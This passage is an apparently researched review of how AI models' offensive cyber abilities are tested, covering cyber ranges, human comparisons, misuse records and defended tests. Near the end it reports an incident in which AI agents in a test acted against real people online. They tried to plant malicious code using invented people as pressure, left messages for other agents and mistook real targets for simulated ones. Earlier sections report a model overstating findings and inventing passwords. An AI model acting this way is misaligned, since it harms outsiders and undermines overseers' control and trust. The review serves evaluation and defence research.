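AISI also switched off a Windows protection that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. This could have made the attack easier, since the models' goal involved obtaining an administrator's login secret. If the protection would have blocked the routes they found, the models would have needed another, though a model that can carry out research for 15 hours might well have found one. The result is best read as applying to a well-protected network with one notable gap. The machines' security updates also dated from before September 2026, which is behind the ideal but not unusual for a real company.

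A model either gained the administrator's secret or it didn't, so the narrow goal avoids the doubt that surrounds the thefts in the Korean emulation plans. But attackers usually want more than control of some machines. The test did not require the models to steal research, disrupt the company or keep their access for weeks, so it shows only that they could reach a position where they might be able to do so.

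It is unclear whether the network's design made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. Adding any of these would give a model more to search through, but also more ways in. Kimi K3's results on the larger RangeBench networks suggest that size alone may matter less than one would expect. The missing cloud services are a bigger gap, because most organisations now use them to manage logins and security, and success on this network doesn't show that a model could attack them.

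Despite these limitations, the comparison between the models holds if all three faced the same setup. Each then had the same head start, missing protection and lack of defenders, yet two succeeded in every completed run and one never did. The high reliability also holds for this network, since a model with an 80% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 runs only about 7% of the time. But all the runs used a single network, so they can't show how often the models would succeed on other hardened networks. Measuring that would require many different networks, as in MHBench.

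The basic finding about planning also holds. The two Astra models, given only a goal and a starting point inside the network, found and completed routes that no designer had prepared for them. AISI reasonably calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could all improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

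### Whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target

The caveats matter in practice because OpenAI's rules for managing risk depend on a similar judgement. OpenAI gives a model its top cyber rating, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

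AISI says that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models because the models met the condition about planning a new attack. The case is good on most points, since the models worked alone, were given only a goal and found routes that the designers had not planted. It is weakest on whether the target was hardened, given the setup error and the missing protection. The attack also began partway in, so "from start to finish" slightly overstates what the models did.

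Irregular had earlier reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two evaluations may not conflict. There is no agreed standard for a hardened target, and Zero Energy, because of its gaps, may not have met the one Irregular used. GPT-6 Astra also needed a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, so a much shorter test could have missed the same ability.

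The higher rating is the sensible choice for a company that has to decide on safeguards before a release, even if the target was imperfect, because few organisations have a flawless network. The NCSC took a similar view of the risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling all organisations that progress in frontier models changes their calculations. This is reasonable advice about preparing for attacks, although Zero Energy by itself does not show that an attack on a typical organisation would succeed.

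### Open-weight models

The caveat about safeguards mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can modify these models to remove their refusals, and no company can monitor what users do with them on their own computers. Testing an open-weight model with safeguards off therefore measures capabilities close to those an attacker could have.

On July 23, 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete, working exploit for a weakness it is given.

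ExploitBench tests an important part of an attack but leaves out most of the planning, because the model doesn't have to find the weakness, decide whether it is worth using or work out what to do after the break-in. On RangeBench, Kimi K3 did far better when its hints included the weaknesses to use. A good score on a benchmark that supplies the weakness would therefore be a poor guide to how often the model could complete an attack alone.

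Zero Energy would be a much better test of that, but AISI has so far published results on it only for OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test models from other laboratories. Testing an open-weight model would be especially useful because, if it succeeds, nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

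## Comparisons with human testers and records of real misuse

AISI's ranges show what a model can do on an undefended network, but not how well a person would do on the same network or whether real attackers use models this way. Some researchers have therefore given people and models the same tasks, and AI companies have published records of how attackers misused their products.

In 2025, the best AI system in a test on a university's network outscored nine of ten professionals. The same year, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude for most of the hands-on work in a spying campaign. Both the test system and the spying campaign relied on software built around the models. Agents from 2026 can do more with simple instructions, but it is still unclear how far a complete beginner could get with them.

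### RAND's trial of people with and without AI

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Participants were either novices or people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in security. The tasks formed three attack chains of different difficulty.

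AI access made little measurable difference in the trial. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI access, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the estimated effects on chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

The trial could easily have missed a benefit from AI that would matter in practice. If half the participants were novices, and half of those had AI, each group had only about 39 people. With groups that small, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 points.

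Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or enough motivation to continue. The trial produced much less evidence that AI helped people complete an attack, which is where planning matters most.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. So the trial measured what people could get from the released products, whereas AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with safeguards off.

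### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's follow-up had a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the people in the trial had eight hours.

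The models were newer than those in the trial, and the agent could run commands itself. Someone using a chatbot has to carry out its advice, notice when a step fails and describe the failure back to it, and each of these can go wrong. RAND's results can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from no longer needing a person to carry out the steps. Running the trial's 2025 models in the same agent would help separate the two.

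Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now carry out complex attack tasks. They base this on having given the agent only simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. They stepped in only when processes stopped responding.

But the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to a new group of novices. It is easy to leave expert knowledge out of an instruction, but much harder to imitate a beginner's mistakes, such as stopping a run that is going well or believing a false report of success.

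Some evidence from competitions conflicts with this. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams planned to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise, and novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks.

Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions, reported a similar pattern. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Because the two groups were so unequal in size, teams probably chose whether to use AI. If so, the weaker teams that used it may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. RAND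 avoided this problem by using random assignment.

Both competition studies came out before RAND ran its agent, and a more capable agent needs less from the person instructing it. At least one real case also supports RAND's finding. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work, though the attacker also left serious gaps in their own work.

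RAND's claim is therefore plausible for poorly protected targets, but nobody has yet shown it by testing novices. It also doesn't extend to well-defended networks. Sperisen and colleagues themselves say that challenges without defenders are becoming too easy to be informative.

The best human teams can still beat the best AI-assisted teams on some measures. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) covers another Hack The Box comparison, in which teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges. Such a result depends partly on how many teams of each kind enter. The March comparison had eight times as many human-only teams as teams with AI, and the best of a large group tends to beat the best of a small one even if the average team is no better.

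### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a university network

RAND's participants were mostly not professionals, and the challenges were artificial. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a large university's live computer science network, which the researchers put at about 8,000 machines.

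The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and paid each $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. Most held security certifications, and seven had discovered weaknesses in published software. Each professional and each agent received a student-level account.

The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS. One model supervises, keeps notes and a task list, and assigns work to other model instances. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it. The researchers tested one version that used only GPT-5 and another that combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

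Testers earned points for each weakness based on how hard it was to find and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. If they confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, they lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of earning them. For example, a critical weakness rated 3 for finding and 3 for exploiting was worth 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points if the tester exploited it, and 3 − 0.2 × 3 + 8 = 10.4 if the tester only confirmed it.

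| Place out of 15 | Tester | Score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

That version of ARTEMIS came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its second place overall doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the points. The professional who came first had studied the network from outside before the test officially began, which may have widened the gap.

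The researchers may also have given ARTEMIS some help. They say they designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing the agent's approach with that of one of the strongest professionals on this network. If the ranked runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited a little from what people had already learned there.

### False alarms and costs

ARTEMIS raised many more false alarms than the professionals. The researchers rejected 18% of the reports from the better version and 45% from the GPT-5 version, including one duplicate. The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, and the researchers rejected two, one of them a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately.

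The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60. The $18 an hour cited in the study's summary for some versions is easy to misread, because the version that cost $18 came seventh.

Neither figure includes the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, and someone had to separate the real findings from the false ones. An organisation that ran an agent on its live systems would probably want to do the same. Model prices have changed since then, so the comparison is most useful as a reminder to include staff time as well as computing in the cost.

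### What the university test shows about planning

The scoring adds up separate weaknesses, so a tester who finds ten unrelated ones can outscore someone who uses a single weakness to take control of the whole network. This is reasonable for a penetration test but reveals little about attack chains. After finding a weakness, the best professionals were more likely to build on it, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. ARTEMIS once reported some minor problems on a device and then missed a critical one.

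To find out why ARTEMIS missed some of the weaknesses that people had found, the researchers gave its GPT-5 version different amounts of help with four of them. It found each one with at least one level of help. The researchers conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, rather than exploiting it. The RangeBench results also support this conclusion.

ARTEMIS also handled graphical displays badly, and eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required using one. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load the server's page. Differences in tools can therefore make either side look more skilled than it is.

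The scaffold mattered a lot. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five professionals, Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none. But on a set of small, separate challenges, ARTEMIS did about as well as CyAgent with the same model (48.6% and 45.9%). The extra software seems to help keep track of a long job on a big network, much as PentestGPT v2 did.

Incalmo, which had succeeded on nearly all of its own simulated networks, stalled here during exploration and found no weaknesses. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task structure. The result strengthens the suspicion that Incalmo was unusually well suited to its own test networks, although it was also built to steal files and take over machines rather than to list weaknesses.

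Ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and ARTEMIS might have come fifth against a stronger group. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the test did not show whether an agent could get past real security staff, even though it ran on a real network. The test used models from 2025, and current ones would probably rank higher.

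### How Anthropic mapped 832 banned accounts

No test can show what attackers choose to do with a model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned, chosen because there was enough detail about what their users had done.

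The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, identified the techniques in it and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK they used. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Most attackers wanted help with preparation. For example, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move between machines in a network. Attackers most need to adapt their plans during this movement, so the records contain relatively little evidence about planning.

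Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 34% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

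Verizon used most of this data in its 2026 report on security breaches. CGTN (2026) quotes the report as finding that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", with a warning that this might already be out of date. TechTarget reports that attackers used AI across 15 techniques, which is the number for a typical attacker, not the total. Verizon's findings do not independently confirm Anthropic's, because both come from the same accounts.

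### Whether orchestration matters more than skill

Guru and colleagues argue that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from the rest. They removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the remaining score. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques correlated with risk about as weakly, at 0.27.

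Using Claude to move through a network was a better sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the researchers expect this to become common too. They think the most dangerous attackers will then stand out for orchestration, meaning they use software that lets a model link many stages of an attack with little human help.

Their main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind the spying campaign. It had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. A list of techniques could not show what made this group different, and ATT&CK had no entry for a model deciding what to do next. Fidelity scores for emulation plans have the same weakness because they also compare lists of techniques.

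The argument about orchestration is plausible, but the data support it less well than the argument about counting techniques. The researchers did not score all 832 accounts for orchestration, so they could not check whether it predicts risk better than skill does. Their case relies heavily on one campaign by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic also describes as well-resourced and professional. The group had both skill and orchestration, and it may have needed the skill to build the software.

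The low correlation with skill could also be due to how the score and skill were measured. The score partly measures how much the model could contribute, and an expert may need less help from the model. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their instructions and use of tools, so it may have underrated skilled attackers who wrote lazy instructions. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is.

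### What people still decided in GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

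According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move from exploring a system to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further, and made the final decision about which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in and the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

The share of the work a model does is a poor measure of how much of the planning it did. An operator who spends five minutes choosing a target and rejecting a false lead may shape the attack more than the model does in several hours of following leads. Operators had false leads to reject because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work.

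Anthropic's account is also unclear about how much of the remaining planning Claude did. Anthropic credits the model with breaking the attack into smaller tasks, but also describes surrounding software that tracked the attack's progress and moved it from one phase to the next. As with Incalmo, the model's planning is hard to separate from the software's. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that a model from 2025 could explore and attack real systems, but weaker evidence that it could plan a campaign.

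### What critics disputed

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security specialist who didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Purpose-built software partly answers his objection, since ARTEMIS ran without a refusal on the same models that refused in other scaffolds, and it far outperformed those scaffolds. Later tests have also made high autonomy more believable, though they can't confirm the 90% figure for this campaign.

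Other critics in the article said that the attackers used well-known tools and that few of the attacks succeeded. The tools were well known, as Anthropic agrees, but an attack can be well planned without new techniques. The success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human teams break into similar targets. If "a handful" means five out of 30, the rate is 17%, which could be good against large technology companies and government agencies.

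Academics also disagreed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubts the 90% figure and calls the campaign "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the individual attacks trivial but thinks it matters that the AI itself largely directed the sequence.

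Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* compared the campaign with test results from late 2025 and concluded, much as Mitrokotsa did, that models were strong on individual steps but unreliable at sustaining a strategy, remembering the state of a network and changing course. That summary was fair at the time and fits Anthropic's account of the decisions people kept, but given the later results on Zero Energy, it no longer describes the best models.

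### Newer cases and the limits of misuse records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations described. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to criminals, lone individuals and politically motivated attackers, partly because anyone can now download software that does much of the same job. If so, attackers no longer need the skill to build orchestration software themselves, which makes the earlier argument about skill more convincing. But people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

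Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Such cases can show that a lone attacker can run a large campaign, but not how often such attackers succeed or whether state groups still do better. CyberScoop summarises Anthropic's message as AI having removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

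All records of this kind leave out the attackers nobody caught, which can make a type of misuse look more or less common than it is. Suppose 1,000 attackers misuse a model, and 100 of them use it inside a victim's network. If the company catches 10% of those 100 and 20% of the rest, they make up about 5% of its records, half their true share. If it catches 20% of the 100 and 10% of the rest, they make up about 18%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its figure of 6.5% is too low, too high or accurate.

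Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. It can miss the parts of an attack that people or other models carried out, and it cannot see attackers who run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on their own machines. Google has also catalogued real misuse attempts, but every company's records have similar gaps.

The company that reports the misuse also sells the model, so it might exaggerate what the model did to make its product look powerful, or play down how long its safeguards failed to stop an attack. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering details such as the invented passwords. Still, outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure without the logs, and releasing those could expose the victims and help other attackers.

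### Where misuse records agree with tests

Tests and records of real misuse agree most clearly about the models of 2025. On test networks, these models rarely got far without software that kept track of the attack, and GTG-1002 had built such software. Most of the banned accounts used Claude for preparation and seldom inside a network, where models working alone failed in tests. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* covers an assessment that described the same failures, including issuing irrelevant commands and losing track of what had already happened. However, attackers may have had other reasons for their choices, such as not trusting a model with access that had been hard to get.

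False claims of success also appear in both kinds of evidence. ARTEMIS reported weaknesses that didn't exist, and Claude gave GTG-1002's operators passwords that didn't work. Most cyber range tests miss false claims made along the way because the tester checks only whether the model reached the goal. A real attacker has to spend time checking the model's claims, and acting on a false one could alert the victim.

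The records contain little evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. Its records also can't include the OpenAI models that beat the Zero Energy range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this was the range's first use. The lack of recorded attacks with these models may reflect safeguards, limited access or a failure to detect attacks, so it is not a sign that the test results are wrong.

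Unlike the tests so far, real campaigns have targets whose staff have not agreed to let the attack continue. GTG-1002 failed against most of its roughly 30 targets, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of those attempts defenders stopped, how many ended because Claude found no way in, and how many Anthropic's bans cut short. That breakdown would be more useful for judging the tests than another estimate of how much of the work the model did.

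## Building test scenarios that resemble real attacks

The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked had security staff who wanted to stop it, and employees and internet services that it could try to exploit. Most test networks have none of these. Adding them makes a test more realistic, but also harder to repeat and sometimes dangerous to people outside the test, so designers have to choose which parts of a real attack to copy.

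Active defenders are probably the most useful addition to current tests, because their absence is the biggest difference between a test network and a well-run company's network. Open internet access is much harder to justify, because in July 2026 agents in an AISI test used it to act against real people. AISI no longer allows it by default.

### Testing the stages that hold attackers back

A designer first has to decide which attacks to copy. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff. They combined these records with incident databases and expert advice to choose seven typical attack chains, favouring attacks that are common and harmful, and that AI might make much easier. The main text lists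 six, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown weaknesses.

The records are a good starting point, but they reflect what attackers thought models could do at the time. Attackers are unlikely to ask for help they don't expect to get, so the records may miss stages of an attack where only a later model would be useful. The incident databases partly make up for this.

For each attack chain, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat against many targets. They argue that AI raises the risk most when it makes one of these stages faster or easier.

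Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each model improves an attacker's chances at different ones.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Average of stages | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 5% | 90% | 62% | 4% |
| Model A | 100% | 5% | 100% | 68% | 5% |
| Model B | 90% | 20% | 90% | 67% | 16% |

Model A has a slightly higher average score across stages, but attackers using model B succeed about three times as often. A benchmark that averaged the stage scores would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

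Bottlenecks also change. If a later model made stage 2 easy, the other stages would matter just as much. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their set of attack chains, which they compare to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation.

They then had 50 challenges built around the bottlenecks, all new so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per attempt, solved 12 of the 50. It solved six of the eight easy challenges and none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack, which was a fair description of one model in early 2025 but is now out of date.

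The challenges about avoiding detection are still useful because they show that a model's success can depend on whether it sees how the detection works. In one, the model had to search a large file system without setting off a detection program. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the detection worked and in 5% when it couldn't. Without that information, its success rate fell from 44% to 10% on a second task and stayed at 10% on a third.

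Rodriguez and colleagues say evaluators underestimate how much AI could help attackers hide. Gemini solved 40% of the challenges that tested hiding, compared with about 6% of those that tested exploiting weaknesses. But some of its best results came when it had information that real defenders would try to keep secret, so it was probably worse at hiding than the comparison suggests.

The researchers propose measuring how much time a model saves an attacker, but their main results are mostly success rates, which don't measure savings in time or money. AISI's figures for the time and cost of runs on Zero Energy are closer to what the framework needs.

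### Judging decisions with attack trees

A test can reproduce the stages of a real attack and still not show why a model failed. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* addresses this by testing models at three levels.

| Level | What the model has to do | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single task | One action, such as adapting a piece of code | Ordering steps and adapting to results |
| Path | Several steps along one route | The choice among whole routes |
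| Campaign | A full attack with several routes, obstacles and uncertainty | Little, but such tests are hard to build, and a leak would spoil them |

Comparing the levels is the most useful part. A model that does well on single tasks but badly on paths made of similar tasks probably has trouble ordering steps or keeping track of results.

Irregular builds its paths and campaigns from attack trees, which are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of reaching it branching out below. In the example of the locked study, the goal is to get the book. One branch goes through the door and requires the key, and another goes through the window and requires somebody to have left it open.

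Because each branch lists its conditions, an evaluator can judge the model's decisions as well as the outcome. A person who tries the window after seeing that it is shut has made a bad decision, while someone who spends ten minutes looking for a key that is in another building may just have been unlucky. Irregular records mistakes such as choosing the wrong branch, planning towards a dead end and acting as if the network were in an impossible state.

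However, the tree contains only the routes its designers thought of. The models that beat Zero Energy found routes nobody had prepared, and a scorer with a fixed tree could have penalized them for leaving it. Irregular also measures how far a model departs from the best possible decisions, which is fair only if those decisions are judged using the information the model had at the time.

Irregular acknowledges that it can only roughly measure how errors build up over a long attack. Keeping the scenarios private is sensible because models could otherwise learn them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the trees are good. Irregular is a testing company that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, so it has a commercial interest in the view that older benchmarks are inadequate. The description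 of CyScenarioBench gives no model scores, so the argument for it depends on its design.

### Choices that change what a score means

Other choices affect a test's validity, which is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure.

| Choice | Benefit | Risk to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the network at the start | Separates planning from exploration | The score overstates what an outsider could do |
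| Plant a route | A solution exists, and testers can score partial progress | A model can succeed by trying familiar weaknesses |
| Add distracting machines | Tests whether the model can tell what is worth attacking | Empty decoys may be easier to dismiss than real machines |
| Add simulated employees | Tests deception, which many real attacks use | The designer decides how easy they are to fool |
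| Add cloud services | Matches how most organisations manage logins | An imitation may behave differently from the real service |

Adding decoy machines is an easy way to make a scenario more realistic. Rodriguez and colleagues criticise common challenges for giving the model one machine or a few, when a real company may have thousands. The decoys in AgentCyberRange partly fixed this. But a real machine with no obvious weakness often contains something useful, such as an old password. If the decoys are empty, a model that learned to abandon such machines quickly would do well in the test but miss useful information in a real company's network.

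Simulated employees are harder to get right. In CyScenarioBench, they have different roles and levels of caution, and they respond when a model tries to deceive them. Irregular says it bases their behaviour on research about real people, but a model's success rate still depends partly on settings the designer chose. Testers could help readers by also reporting how often a simple, fixed message fools the same employees.

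Cloud services run on other companies' computers, so an isolated range can include only imitations of them. To use the real services, a designer has to connect the range to the outside world, which makes the agents much harder to contain.

### What active defenders add

Evaluators have two main reasons for adding defenders. First, RAND's researchers and AISI both concluded that the best models now beat many undefended networks so reliably that the results no longer show which model is better. Second, real targets have people or software trying to stop the attack, so a test without defenders can't measure how often an attack would succeed in practice. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that evaluators were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

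The best direct evidence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which ran a language-model attacker on several kinds of test network, some of them both with and without AI defenders. Depending on the scenario, the attacker reached 41–100% of its targets without defenders and 0–55% with them.

On two networks from MHBench, with 6 and 30 machines, the most effective defence cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to 0%. On a simulated company network, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and progressed about a third as fast.

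A score of zero doesn't show whether the attacker could have avoided notice, because the defenders could repair weaknesses as well as watch for intruders. On MHBench they finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes of an attack that lasted up to an hour, so the attacker may have failed because the planted route was gone. That is good defence, but a designer who wants to measure evasion could let defenders detect and respond to an attack while forbidding them to fix the planted weaknesses beforehand.

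The attacker's score also depends heavily on the defender. On the company network, a small security model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. If a test reported only the attacker's results, readers could think the attacker was strong when it succeeded because the defense was poor.

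Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult because both sides benefit from better models. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because they did not follow the same contest across several generations of models. Attack and defence may not improve at the same speed. If defenders improved faster, every attacker might score zero, which would be as useless for comparing models as a range that every attacker beats. Most of the researchers work for a security company or a provider of cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

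### The price of a defended test

Defenders make a test more expensive. In the ARTEMIS study, a professional cost $60 an hour. At that rate, having one person watch GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy would add about $920 to the $168 spent on the model. Over 12 runs, the person would add about $11,000. An AI defender would probably be cheaper, but in one arrangement, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a separate agent on every machine, so the cost grows with the network.

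Repeatability is a bigger problem. A language model may act differently on each run, so results vary more when both the attacker and the defender are models than when only one is. Testers therefore need more runs to measure a difference between attackers. They also need to keep the defender the same, or a new attacker could score better just because it faced a weaker opponent. That is difficult with a commercial model, because the company may change or withdraw it.

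Scripted defenders respond to the same event in the same way, which makes comparisons fairer, but a model might learn to predict them. A sensible compromise would be to test each attacker on the same network with no defender, with a scripted defender and with an AI defender. The first two conditions would allow comparisons over time, and the third would better show how the attacker copes with an opponent that adapts.

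### The August 2026 incident report

A defender with administrator rights is another capable agent that might do something its designers didn't intend. The test's design therefore has to include containment from the start, meaning measures that keep everything in the test from affecting the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, shows what can happen when it doesn't.

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. As usual in such tests, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

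In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases an alert person narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

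AISI had given all the agents a way to reach the outside, so none of them broke out of its test environment. Other factors also contributed to the agents' behaviour. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, since this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. The monitoring was for general security and did not follow the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

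The incident also made the test less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created, so the runs were no longer independent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). Because some agents may have been following others, this percentage should not be taken as the probability that a new run would do the same.

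It is unclear how far the model understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

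This matters for any test with simulated employees. A model that deceives one may have recognised the simulation, so its behaviour might be a poor guide to how it would treat a real person. Mistaking real people for simulated ones is more dangerous, and this seems to have happened in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model thought nobody was real, which seems right given how unreliable that judgement was.

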